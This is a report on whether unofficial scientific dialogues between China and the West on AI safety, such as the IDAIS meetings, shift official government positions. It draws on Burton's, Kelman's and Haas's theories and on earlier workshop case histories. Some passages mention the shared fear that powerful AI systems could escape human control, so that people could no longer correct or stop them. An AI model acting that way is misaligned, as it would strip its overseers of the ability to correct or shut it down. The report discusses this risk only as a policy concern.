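# Unofficial scientific dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, and whether they change official positions

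## What an unofficial dialogue is and what it can recognise

From 17 to 19 April 2026, AI scientists from China and the West met in London at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. They included Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the meeting, the participants drafted and signed a joint statement asking states to "recognise the common threat" of cyberattacks and biological attacks that AI makes easier. The text appears in Chinese and English in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

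The meeting was the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series those four scientists began in October 2023. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the earlier meetings took place in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. IDAIS continues a decades-old practice in which private citizens from rival or hostile states meet without a mandate to negotiate, hoping that what they come to accept will influence what their governments say and do. This report examines whether that hope is justified for AI. The scientists who signed in London had already recognised the threat and wanted states to do the same, but they could not recognise it on a state's behalf.

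### The tracks

Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer, coined the usual name for the practice in 1981. He called official diplomacy "track one" and unofficial attempts to resolve differences "track two". Peter Jones, in *What Is Track Two Diplomacy?*, regrets the word "diplomacy" because diplomats officially represent a country, and the people who take part in track two almost never do.

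**Track one** is official talks between people who speak for their governments. *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* (Burgess and Burgess, 2010) includes private citizens whom a government appoints to act for it, as Washington has done with former president Jimmy Carter. The United States and China held their first track-one dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and several Chinese ministries and regulators took part in support of the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Such delegates can commit their governments to whatever those governments have authorised.

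**Track two** consists of unofficial meetings between people from rival states who have no mandate to negotiate. The academics, journalists, retired officials and company researchers who attend can promise only what they will do themselves, such as writing an article, briefing a former colleague or coming to the next meeting. CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) describes a typical delegation, which met its American counterpart by video link in February 2025 and included Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador in Washington, alongside AI experts and scholars. In October 2025, American and Chinese former officials and experts met off the record in Beijing and produced the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). The title can mislead, because the agreement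 is only among the people who attended.

**Track 1.5** lies between the two, because the meeting is unofficial but some serving officials attend in a private capacity. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes an August 2026 meeting as the third dialogue of its kind. Representatives of Chinese government agencies and think tanks met an American group that included the Asia Society, a private organisation. Officials in such meetings cannot make binding commitments, but they can tell their ministries what they heard. Usage of the term varies. Burgess and Burgess note that some people call a meeting track 1.5 when officials use the informal methods of track two, and others when officials authorise a private person to act as go-between.

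Real meetings don't always fit one category, and IDAIS is an example. Most who sign its statements are scientists, which sets it apart from the usual track two on AI. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, complained that foreign-policy and military people dominated those dialogues and that few technical experts came. Yet the lists of names in International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include Karine Perset, who was then acting head of the AI division at the OECD, an intergovernmental body, and Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator. In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, the scientists also presented their finished text to officials or policymakers. The drafting is therefore track two with an official or two taking part, while the presentation is close to track 1.5.

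Governments have long been uneasy about unofficial dialogues. Congress passed the Logan Act in 1799 after a private citizen, Dr Logan, sailed to Paris to discuss Franco-American relations with the French government. The act still threatens up to three years in prison for unauthorised dealings that aim to influence a foreign government in a dispute with the United States. Jones writes that most of Montville's colleagues thought unofficial dialogues irrelevant or a nuisance. Ryan Hass, a former American official now at Brookings, has met scepticism about them both inside government and since leaving it. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, point out two more specific risks in dialogues on AI. Participants might pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more dangerous systems, or might accidentally reveal how capable their own country's systems are. They think many subjects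 avoid both risks, including red lines, which are capabilities or behaviours that AI systems must never be allowed to have or show.

### Three things a meeting can recognise

Recognition means one side's acceptance that the other's concerns or standing are genuine and must be taken into account. People who praise a dialogue for "building mutual recognition" may mean that the sides recognise any of three things. One is *sincerity*, meaning that the other side really fears what it claims to fear or holds the view it puts forward. Another is *standing*, meaning that the other side is competent and an equal whose consent matters. The third is a *common danger* that threatens both. These often occur together, but the record of dealings over AI suggests that recognising one does not lead to recognising the others.

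Participants in an unofficial dialogue can recognise each other's sincerity without agreeing that they face a common danger. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who joined unofficial talks with the Chinese on military AI around 2020, told DefenseScoop (2024) that it took the Americans a while to understand that the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. An answer that sounds evasive in a negotiation may reflect an honest difference of definition, and learning this is useful even if neither side thinks the weapon endangers both of them. In another exchange, both sides were talking about safety, but the Americans did not believe that the Chinese official cared about it. A senior official told the same outlet that the Chinese official had proposed a "75% safety level", perhaps as a joke, and the astonished Americans had asked whether he was content with a 25 per cent risk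 of accidents.

Standing can be at issue when the other two are not. In July 2026 an American commerce official, Bill Guidera, complained to China's cyberspace regulator that Chinese laboratories were training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, a September 2026 report by Olcott, Leahy and colleagues, says Chinese officials rejected the charge and answered that it ignored their companies' independent innovations. By raising the matter with the regulator, Guidera accepted that it had the power to act. But his complaint cast doubt on China's standing as an equal in the technology, which seems to explain much of the Chinese irritation. The dispute was over a grievance and involved no common danger. Some Chinese writers claim equality outright. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, summarises an article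 arguing that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective governance of AI. That view grants the Americans standing and claims the same for China, and someone could hold it while doubting everything Washington says about its motives.

A common danger is the easiest of the three to put into writing. In November 2024 Washington and Beijing agreed that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI. The agreement did not end their rivalry and was not meant to, as The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) observes. By September 2026 the two countries shared more fears about AI. President Xi Jinping had warned in June of a "loss of control", in which people can no longer correct or stop a system, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for slower development. But China's government took the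 calls for a slowdown as an American effort to assert technological dominance, according to an analyst quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Chinese experts likewise shared the fear but doubted the offer of a slowdown. People who had taken part in unofficial talks that month told Olcott and colleagues that both sides feared very powerful systems escaping control. Xiao Qian, whose institute at Tsinghua had joined those talks, then said Chinese experts were disappointed with an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because he had tied the slowdown to keeping America ahead of China.

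Agreement is probably easier when the danger comes from neither side. In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, which is about stopping "non-state actors" from misusing biology. The London statement is also mainly about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. A Chinese and an American scientist can both sign such a text without conceding anything about how their own governments or companies behave. They would have to concede more to sign a statement about the race between the two countries' laboratories.

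### Recognition, agreement, endorsement, commitment

Reports of these meetings tend to run four things together, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

To *recognise* a concern is to accept that it is real. To *agree* is to hold the same view of it, or of what to do about it. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, recognised concerns shared with China while agreeing on little when he spoke in New York on 10 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted the two countries to guard against shared risks but told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. To *endorse* a text is to support it publicly in one's own name. When the IDAIS scientists showed their red lines to senior Chinese officials in Beijing in March 2024, the officials "expressed enthusiasm",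 according to the organisers. That is encouraging, though the organisers had an interest in a favourable account. The officials did not endorse the red lines, since none of them signed or adopted anything.

A *commitment* is a promise to act that others can hold its maker to. Governments often stop short of making one. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, as China-US Focus notes, but the undertakings that SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes from it are soft: to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern" and to "support" a research network. According to Bessent, the two governments have also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. That undertaking is firmer, because anyone can check whether the channel exists.

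### Whose signature

Since nobody at a track-two meeting can commit a government, the weight of a joint statement depends on who signed it and what each signatory risks by signing.

A scientist contributes knowledge and reputation to these dialogues. When Bengio signs a statement about loss of control, officials learn that someone who understands the systems takes the danger seriously and will say so in front of his peers. His signature commits neither his university nor Canada. Similarly, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements without committing Anthropic to anything. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement as an individual, but he had the authority to commit his company, so outsiders have to guess whether he meant to speak for it in any way.

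Former officials, by contrast, bring a sense of what their old ministry could accept and contacts who still work there. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Her signature is some evidence that Beijing did not object, since Burgess and Burgess warn that unofficial dialogue is impossible where governments will not give it "space", for instance by refusing passports. But a government can let a respected retired diplomat attend a meeting because it has nothing to lose, so its permission is weak evidence of interest and no evidence that it has changed its position.

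When a government signs, it puts a position on record in its own name. Other governments can quote the text back at it, its own ministries can cite it when they want money or authority, and a later reversal needs explaining. This holds even when the text has no legal force, which is why a bland communiqué can matter more than a bold statement by thirty professors. (The professors' statement will nearly always be the better read.)

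### Four tests of transfer

Researchers who study dialogue use the word *transfer* for the effects of a meeting on the world outside it. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) quotes a definition that includes effects on "other groups, practices, or policies". This report uses the word more narrowly, for the movement of ideas, people or changed attitudes from an unofficial meeting into official positions or negotiations. Transfer is harder to show than changes in the participants, whom researchers can at least survey. Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy*, a study of unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia, examines the two separately. It considers first whether the talks taught participants to think more cooperatively about security, and then whether their ideas influenced official policy.

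A claim that an unofficial dialogue on AI moved a government should pass four tests:

1. *Content.* The official text matches the experts' text in something specific.
2. *Order.* The experts said it first.
3. *Path.* Documents or named witnesses connect the experts' meeting to the people who wrote the official text.
4. *Rivals.* Other explanations of the match are weaker.

Suppose one of the two governments required companies that make DNA to order to screen both their orders and their customers. NTI and CACDA called for this in their February 2026 statement, and the London scientists called for compulsory screening in April. The policy would do well on the content test because mandatory screening is a specific measure. A sentence saying that AI must remain under human control would be a much weaker match, because almost anyone might have written it.

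The order of events is a simple but unreliable test of influence. The London signatories wanted governments to build on "existing national regulatory frameworks", so some screening rules were already there, and only what was new in the official measure could count. Publication dates can also be misleading. The organisers date the first IDAIS statement 31 October 2023, one day before the Bletchley Declaration appeared, but a summit declaration takes longer than a day to draft. What matters is when officials settled their wording, which outsiders rarely know. Influence can also run the other way, when scholars take up a phrase because they know that their government already favours it.

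A good document for tracing the path from a statement to an official position would be a memorandum in which an official cites the statement, or a record that a signatory advised the drafters. Many signatories hold advisory posts. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three IDAIS statements, was by 2024 a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and someone in his position could pass ideas from one group to the other. Such access shows only that transfer was possible. Bessent gave his November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which helps to convene the track-two talks on the digital economy, but this does not show where his ideas came from.

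The last test, which enthusiasts skip, is whether the official position would have changed without the dialogue. If a government required screening tomorrow, two unofficial groups could claim the credit, and both might be wrong. Officials read the same scientific papers as the scientists, have their own laboratories and intelligence services, and watch what the other government does. They can also learn in a week from an alarming incident what participants in a dialogue have been saying for years.

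These tests will miss some real influence, because many of the meetings are off the record and officials who pick up an idea there have no reason to cite the source. Failing to find a path from the dialogue to the official position is therefore weaker evidence against transfer than finding that the official position came first, which nearly rules it out. A claim that passes all four tests shows at most that the dialogue contributed to the official position, since a government that was ready to listen had its own reasons to be.

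## Theories of how a private meeting could change a government's position

An unofficial meeting decides nothing itself, so it can change a government's position only through the people who attend. Scholars have offered two explanations of how those people might do this. John Burton and Herbert Kelman, who began their work in the 1960s, thought that a well-run meeting could change how participants saw the other side, and that participants could then change minds at home. The American political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that experts can influence governments without such a change of view, because governments turn to them when facing problems they do not understand. Both explanations partly fit IDAIS. Its members meet across a political divide, as Burton's and Kelman's participants did, but officials also have reason to listen to them for their expertise, regardless of the meeting.

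### Burton's controlled communication

Burton was a former senior Australian diplomat who founded a centre for the analysis of conflict at University College London. In the mid-1960s he began inviting high-level representatives of hostile parties to confidential discussions at a university with a panel of political and social scientists. He called this controlled communication. He first tried it on a conflict involving Indonesia, as Kelman (2015) recalls in *The Development of Interactive Problem Solving*, and then on Cyprus. *Controlled Communication in the Resolution of Conflict* (Burton, 1969) compares the technique to casework, in which a social worker helps a client to think a problem through. The panel controlled the discussion but left the parties to find the answer themselves.

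Burton avoided bargaining because he thought it could not settle the conflicts that mattered most. *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution* (Demirdöğen, 2011) traces his reasoning to the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who ranked human needs from food and shelter up to recognition and fulfilment. Burton dropped the ranking and held that people pursue identity, security and recognition all at once and relentlessly, and that if a society denies them these things, they will seek them by other means, including war. Negotiators can divide land, money or water between two sides, but they cannot divide a people's identity.

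The parties should therefore first work out which needs each is threatening. Burton expected that they would find outcomes acceptable to both once each side knew how the other saw the relationship, what alternatives existed and how its present policies were harming it. This is optimistic, because two sides may understand each other well and still want incompatible things, in which case better communication only makes the disagreement clearer.

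According to Nadim Rouhana's *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (2000), decision-makers in Burton's original design would choose the participants, who would look for a solution and report it to them. Rouhana, who ran workshops with Kelman and has also criticized them in depth, notes that few later practitioners stated their goals so specifically.

### Inside a Kelman workshop

Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, joined Burton's panel for the Cyprus meeting in November 1966. He held his own first workshop in 1971, and over the next four decades he helped organise or run some eighty workshops and related events, most of them between Israelis and Palestinians. Two of his articles in *Pioneers in Peace Psychology* (Wessells, McKay and Roe, 2010), a journal issue devoted to his work, describe how a typical workshop proceeds.

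The organisers first choose three to six people from each side. They look for parliamentarians, former ministers and officers, senior journalists, and academics who also write for newspapers. They want people from the political mainstream who are curious about a negotiated solution and willing to sit with the other side as equals. They rarely invite serving officials, because of a dilemma Kelman and Cohen (1976) raised in *The Problem-Solving Workshop*. Officials can act at once on what they learn but are less likely to learn anything because they have to defend their government's line, while private scholars can think freely but may have no influence on people in power. Kelman's compromise was to invite influential people who held no government office.

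Each side then meets the facilitators alone for four or five hours, and the two sides spend about two and a half days together, often over a weekend. Kelman preferred to hold these meetings at a university. Hostile parties normally have to appear unyielding in front of each other, but a place where talk is "just academic" gives them an excuse not to.

Seven ground rules protect the conversation. Nobody may reveal outside the room who said what, and there is no audience, publicity or recording. Participants address each other and not their supporters at home. They analyse the conflict without trying to win an argument, and treat it as a shared problem without assigning blame. Nobody expects them to reach agreement. Each side's needs and fears get the same consideration, whatever the balance of power outside. The facilitators' only role is to guide the discussion.

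The facilitators, usually three of them, select and brief the participants, set the agenda and keep order. They summarise, ask for clarification, and point out when an exchange in the room resembles the wider conflict. They do not propose solutions, judge ideas or settle disputes about history. Most importantly, the two sides can draw some trust from their relationship with the facilitators before they trust each other. Kelman openly acknowledged that he was not neutral, as a Jew who had grown up in the Zionist movement, and he worked with Palestinian and other Arab colleagues to balance the team.

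The discussion begins with each side sharing information about the mood and range of opinion in its community, mainly to put participants at ease. Each side then describes its fundamental needs and fears, which a solution would have to address before people at home could accept it. The other side may ask questions but not argue. It must then summarise what it heard, and the first side corrects the summary. Mutual acknowledgment can occur at this point, because each side hears its own fears stated by its adversary in words it accepts.

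The facilitators ask for solutions only after this, and each proposal has to meet the needs of both sides. The participants then discuss the political and psychological constraints that would make it hard to win support for their ideas at home. Kelman kept this for late in the agenda because people who start with the obstacles rarely come up with ideas. He also thought it one of the most instructive parts, since parties to a bitter conflict know their own constraints well and tend to forget that the enemy has any. If time allows, the group considers how to overcome those constraints, for instance through reassuring gestures that each government could make.

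After the meeting, participants may repeat the ideas they heard but not who said them. *Interactive Problem Solving* (Kelman, 1998) describes the ultimate goal as carrying insights from the meeting into the political debate and decision-making of both communities. Participants do almost all of this work themselves, without an agenda or a facilitator.

### Why acknowledgment comes before bargaining

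Kelman put needs and fears ahead of proposals partly because people who propose solutions before they know the problem tend to solve the wrong one. More fundamentally, parties who believe their national existence is at stake fear that one concession will lead to another until nothing remains. They won't enter serious talks, or stay in them, without some assurance that the other side accepts their right to exist. Kelman therefore saw acknowledgment of identity as a condition of productive bargaining, and a side that withheld it as a reward for reaching a deal might never reach one.

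He also drew on research about how people protect their picture of an enemy. Demirdöğen explains that they attribute an enemy's hostile acts to character and friendly acts to circumstances. A generous offer in a negotiation may therefore change nothing, because the recipient takes it for a trick or the result of pressure. People find it harder to dismiss what they learn from hearing the other side accurately describe its own fears. Kelman added that people become willing to accommodate another group's identity only when they feel sure of their own.

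Kelman did not ask participants to concede that the other side was right or to give up their belief in the justice of their cause, and he did not suggest that both sides were equally to blame.

A diplomat would object that recognition is a bargaining chip, which a government shouldn't give away before talks begin. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) wanted Israel to recognise it, and for years Israel refused even to negotiate with it. Kelman's method avoids this objection because his participants hold no office, so they can acknowledge the other side's fears without making a concession on their government's behalf. For the same reason, the method needs transfer, since someone still has to persuade the government to offer recognition itself.

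### How the effect is supposed to travel

Kelman thought that workshops influence official negotiations in three ways. Participants learn to talk productively with the other side, and some later become negotiators, advisers or ministers. They also bring ideas into the debate at home, for example about who could legitimately negotiate and what a settlement might look like. Finally, workshops help create a wider belief that there is a partner on the other side and that agreement is possible. Kelman credited workshops, along with many other unofficial efforts, with a "modest but not insignificant" part in preparing the 1993 Oslo agreement between Israel and the PLO, though he admitted that he had no systematic evidence.

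These channels differ in how easily anyone can check them. An investigator can trace people by comparing a list of participants with a later list of negotiators. Ideas can be traced through speeches and articles, although the same idea often has several sources. Atmosphere is the hardest to check, and Rouhana divides it into smaller effects. Meetings between enemies may gradually get the public used to such contact. Over time, enough influential people may also have attended one that a leader who wants to negotiate already has supporters. Rouhana adds that a government must already have its own reasons to change its position, and that there was no clear empirical evidence for Kelman's three claims.

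Ronald Fisher, another scholar of these workshops, reviewed earlier studies in 1983 in *Third Party Consultation as a Method of Intergroup Conflict Resolution*. He called the underlying theory rudimentary and warned against assuming that the method had been shown to work. *Transfer Effects from Problem‐Solving Workshops to Negotiations* (Fisher, 2020) offers a flow model with eight successive components, which cover both the process of transfer and its results. The model draws on existing models of intervention and on frameworks for evaluating workshops. It improves on Kelman's three channels by putting events in order, so a researcher can ask how far a given dialogue got.

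Transfer may also be fragile because it depends on a sequence of steps. If each of eight steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about one time in six. This figure is only an illustration, since real steps are not independent and an idea that fails by one route may succeed by another. But it may help explain why good meetings so often seem to have no effect. Fisher concludes that the exact contribution of workshops to a peace process is "likely unknowable".

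### Epistemic communities

Haas argued that some problems are so technical that officials cannot tell what will happen if they act, or even which policy would serve their country's interests. They therefore look for people who can tell them. An epistemic community, in his terms, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from several disciplines and many countries, but they share values that explain why the problem matters, beliefs about what causes it, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal.

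Influence then begins when officials become uncertain, often because of a crisis or a surprising discovery. They consult the experts, who describe the problem, explain what is at stake for the country and narrow the range of sensible policies. Some of the experts take posts in ministries or on advisory bodies, where their view becomes routine and outlasts the crisis. This process has little to do with reconciliation. Haas had seen a similar process in efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, where the governments that gave marine scientists and ecologists access to decisions became the strongest supporters of the joint plan.

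Members of such a community don't need to have met the other side or acknowledged its fears. An Algerian and a French chemist who measure the same pollutant and trust the same instruments can give their governments similar advice without discussing colonial history. In Haas's theory, participants influence policy through their expertise rather than through the connections at home that Kelman's participants use.

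The weak point of Haas's account is that governments choose their experts. A minister who has already decided on a policy can usually find a professor to recommend it, and to outsiders the professor will seem to have influenced the decision. The theory also explains less when officials know exactly what they want or when experts contradict one another in public.

### Testing the argument from private acknowledgment

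Stated as an argument, Kelman's hope depends on five premises:

1. Participants leave the meeting accepting a concern of the other side that they did not accept before.
2. They go on accepting it after they return home.
3. They tell other people, in terms strong enough to make a difference.
4. Officials hear this and believe it.
5. Those officials have the freedom and a reason to act on it.

If all five hold, the official position should change. According to Rouhana, for a workshop to achieve even its immediate aims, participants must at least learn something, retain it and use it.

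Workshops may do little to change participants' attitudes, because the people who come may already be sympathetic to the other side. Rouhana observes that many participants had begun to see the enemy as human long before they were invited. Kelman's selection rules make this likely, since they exclude anyone who refuses to meet the other side as an equal. Kelman replied that he recruited from the mainstream, near the political centre, and not only from the peace camp. He could add that sympathetic participants still have much to learn, since someone who has wished the other side well for years may know nothing of the factions, laws and elections that limit its leaders. This is a fair defence, but it changes the claim. If participants arrive already sympathetic, the workshop mostly gives them information, and a critic may ask whether a good briefing would have done as much.

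What participants do learn may not last. They return to a place where everyone explains each new outrage from one point of view, and Rouhana calls the result "unlearning", which is half of the re-entry problem. He saw signs of it in his work with Kelman, where people who had met repeatedly for years could not always use earlier insights to make sense of new events, especially when relations outside were at their worst. Kelman's practical answer was to bring the same people back, which he first managed in 1990, after two decades in which politics, money and logistics had allowed only single meetings. One weekend is rarely enough, and meeting again helps participants relearn what they have lost.

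The other half of the re-entry problem is credibility. A participant who comes home speaking sympathetically about the enemy's fears may be accused of disloyalty and lose the influence that earned the invitation. Rouhana expects many participants to keep quiet or to qualify what they learned so heavily that little of it gets across. Kelman therefore thought there should be a limit to how friendly a workshop became. He wanted an "uneasy coalition", in which participants trust each other only enough to believe that the others want peace for reasons of their own. A participant can then report at home that the adversary has an interest in a settlement, which sounds like information about the adversary rather than sympathy for it. This seems the strongest of Kelman's replies, because it changes what participants can report when they return. It doesn't help where people treat any contact with the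 other side as betrayal.

Officials may hear the message and discount it, and sometimes they helped shape it from the start. Most Palestinians who worked with Kelman wanted to make sure they weren't seen as rivals to the PLO, and he visited its leader, Yasser Arafat, partly in the hope that he would approve of their taking part. Such approval protects participants and means that someone in the leadership will read their reports. It also lets leaders use the meeting. Rouhana describes people who, by arrangement with policymakers, float an idea to see how the other side reacts, which can be valuable to both sides. A more cynical government might allow a dialogue so that it can appear reasonable without changing its position.

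Kelman's ground rules offer some protection against a government taking part for show, since the meeting has no audience, publicity or record. A government can still benefit from letting people know that a meeting took place. The secrecy that provides this protection also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a government was listening or performing.

The hardest objection to Kelman's approach concerns power. In his workshop the two sides are equals, and the ideas they produce meet both sides' needs equally. Outside it, one side is usually stronger, and Rouhana points out that the stronger side generally rejects such ideas because they do not reflect its advantage. Kelman replied that he never meant the two sides were equally powerful in the world. Participants should discuss the imbalance, but Israelis could not dismiss Palestinian concerns on the ground that Palestinians were weaker,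 and Palestinians could not dismiss Israeli concerns on the ground that Israel was the oppressor. This is a sensible rule for a conversation, but it does not explain why a strong government should accept the result.

Rouhana's partial answer is that an idea the stronger side rejects today may remain available until the balance shifts through a change of leader, outside pressure or a damaging stalemate. He reports that the political scientist Alexander George called this a capital investment in political ideas, and adds that it could yield nothing. On this view, a dialogue affects which ideas are available to a government when something else leads it to change its position. This is a weaker claim than the premises suggest, but a more believable one.

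### What the theories predict for scientists

Each theory leads to a different forecast for the scientists in IDAIS than for Israelis and Palestinians. The scientists share a discipline, and they can sign a statement about AI and biological weapons without conceding another nation's right to exist. Their governments are rivals, but the scientists are not parties to an ethnic conflict.

Burton's theory suggests that the scientists will easily agree about the danger of losing control of AI, but that their agreement will not resolve the main political quarrel, because it does not address an unmet need for recognition. The quarrel over distillation was largely about standing, and by Burton's reasoning, such grievances will obstruct official cooperation however many experts agree about the danger. A follower of Burton would invite the people who feel slighted and ask them what they need before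 asking them to sign anything.

When Kelman's theory is applied to these dialogues, its early premises matter less and its later ones more. The scientists have little to unlearn, because their colleagues at home read the same research. The re-entry problem is also mild while the discussion is about dangers from terrorists or from the machines themselves. It should worsen quickly once the discussion reaches export controls, or which country's laboratories should slow down first, because a scientist who accepts the other side's case on those questions can look like its advocate. Kelman's worry about cohesion also applies. Researchers who get on very well across a border may seem to their own officials to be lobbying for their profession's view, when the officials want to know what the other country thinks.

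IDAIS also departs from Kelman's rules because its participants agree on a text and publish it. From 1994 to 1999, Kelman and Rouhana ran a working group that set out to publish joint papers. According to Wessells and colleagues, the prospect of public authorship constrained the participants and forced changes to the method. Publication gives outsiders a text to which they can apply the content test, but it probably makes participants less candid, since people who know they will have to sign a statement have a reason to avoid subjects on which they couldn't sign one.

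Haas's theory seems the closest fit, and its predictions are the easiest to check. Scientists should have the most influence when officials are most uncertain, for example after an incident that nobody in a ministry can explain. Their influence should depend on whether signatories hold advisory posts, and it should fall as governments build their own technical institutes or hear from eminent researchers who think the danger is exaggerated. It should also appear in countries that sent nobody to the meetings, provided that their officials listen to scientists who read the same papers. If policy changes in much the same way in those countries, the dialogue has added little to the influence the science already had.

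Even then, a meeting might give officials information about the other government. A Chinese official can learn from an American paper what its authors believe about loss of control, but a Chinese scientist who has spent three days with them can also tell him what they are advising their own government and whether anyone there is listening. This matters if each government hesitates mainly because it expects the other to press on. Rouhana makes a similar point about workshops, where participants can report with some authority that many people on the other side would accept an idea. The value of such reports depends on what officials believe about the foreign scientists. If officials suspect that those scientists have no influence or are repeating their government's line, they will learn very little about what the other government will do from proof that the experts agree.

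## Case histories of problem-solving workshops

Burton and Kelman both tried their ideas on ongoing conflicts, and other scholars soon adopted and changed the method. The meetings that seem to have influenced governments most were those whose participants were already close to those governments. This is a difficulty for a theory in which private people change officials' minds.

### Burton's London meetings

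In September 1963 Malaya, Singapore and two British territories in northern Borneo, Sabah and Sarawak, formed the federation of Malaysia. Indonesia, which governs most of Borneo, opposed the federation through Konfrontasi, a campaign of border raids and hostile diplomacy. Burton's academic colleagues had challenged him to show that his ideas could succeed where diplomats had failed, and he had contacts in Indonesia. According to Mitchell, a colleague who wrote a history of Burton's practical work, Burton brought representatives of Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore to London for a week in December 1965, and the meetings continued until May 1966. The panel's members came mainly from University College London, the London School of Economics and the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on how groups behave.

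Fred Emery of the Tavistock, a member of the panel, described the meetings soon afterward in *The Rationalization of Conflict* (1966). He admitted that too many social scientists attended the early sessions and spoke to impress one another. When some of them tried to discuss Sabah and Sarawak directly, each delegation promptly defended its government's public position. When one panel member asked the parties to list their pay-offs, as they might in bargaining, they refused.

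The parties made progress when the discussion moved to the British troops stationed in Singapore and Malaya. The panel had planned to look for a topic close to the main quarrel on which the parties' interests converged, hoping they would then see the quarrel differently. Emery reports that the parties afterwards had little difficulty agreeing about Sabah and Sarawak. They seem to have acknowledged a common interest in their region, which they and the panel used as the reference point instead of any one nation.

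The governments reached an accord in Bangkok in May 1966 and signed a peace settlement on 11 August. Mitchell says there is strong evidence that ideas and drafts from London contributed, but he does not present it. A confidential report of 27 January 1966 among Burton's papers might supply some of it. Its archive record, *Analysis of Conflict Conference (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore)* (1966), describes the participants as representatives of the three governments and mentions a schedule of undertakings for each. This is hard to reconcile with Emery's statement that the meetings decided only what to explore and when. If the archive record is right, the participants could take ideas directly to their governments. A historian could apply the content test properly by comparing the schedule with the Bangkok terms.

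The order of events is less favourable to Burton. After a failed coup on 1 October 1965, the Indonesian army began to push aside President Sukarno, who had started Konfrontasi. By early December, before or just as the London meetings began, Indonesia was quietly relaxing the campaign while insisting that nothing had changed. British headquarters in Borneo had good reason to credit its own operations, but it attributed the peace to a change in Indonesian strategy. The London meetings may well have helped officials find terms for a peace that Indonesia's new rulers already wanted, which would be a useful contribution but a smaller one than changing a government's position.

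Burton's next case was Cyprus, where the Greek and Turkish communities had been fighting since the end of 1963. In the summer of 1966 he approached their leaders, President Makarios and Vice President Kutchuk. The United Nations Secretary-General encouraged him because the UN's own mission had stalled. Representatives of the two communities met in London for a week that autumn. Mitchell reports that they found no solution, but that tension on the island eased afterwards, with fewer blockades of villages and freer travel, and that official talks followed in 1968. Mitchell says less about what either side acknowledged.

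Mitchell thinks the workshop "undoubtedly had some influence" on the arrangements for those talks. But the talks came more than a year after the workshop, and in November 1967 Turkey threatened to invade and Greece agreed to withdraw troops from the island. Narrowly avoiding a war is a strong rival explanation for a government's interest in talking.

### Fermeda and Stirling

Two Yale professors, the psychologist Leonard Doob and the political scientist William Foltz, consulted Burton's centre before holding their own workshop. In August 1969 they brought eighteen people, six each from Somalia, Ethiopia and Kenya, to Fermeda, a hotel in the Italian Alps. Somalia claimed border regions of Ethiopia and Kenya where many ethnic Somalis lived. The participants spent much of two weeks in sensitivity-training groups, whose members examine how they are treating one another. Two of the groups each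 drafted a border proposal, but the full workshop could not agree on either. Army officers seized power in Somalia that October, and in 1977 Somalia invaded Ethiopia.

Fermeda shows how loosely scholars use the word "workshop". Rouhana distinguishes meetings that work on participants' own feelings, those that work on how individuals treat each other, and those that analyse the relationship between two societies. Burton and Kelman aimed at the relationship between societies. Doob and Foltz concentrated much more on individuals, and Rouhana observes that people who have come to discuss politics may find that approach improper. He adds that very different activities share the name, so the success of one kind of meeting is poor evidence for another.

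In 1972 Doob and Foltz used group methods again, at Stirling in Scotland, with 56 Catholics and Protestants from Belfast. Nine months later they interviewed 40 of them. Doob and Foltz (1974) called the results "not clear-cut" in *The Impact of a Workshop upon Grass-Roots Leaders in Belfast*. Many participants said that the workshop had helped them personally, and some had carried out plans they made there despite intimidation. The 16 who were not interviewed may have been the ones the workshop helped least, or they may have been hard to find because of the conflict in Belfast.

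The same issue of the journal carried a fierce reply to their articles. Boehringer, Bayley and colleagues (1974), in *The destructive application of group techniques to a conflict*, charged that the organisers had set vague and contradictory goals, and that the workshop therefore failed on its own terms and harmed many participants. Boehringer and colleagues all gave Belfast addresses, so they were better placed than anyone at Yale to see what happened to participants after they went home from Stirling, though living amid the conflict did not guarantee detachment.

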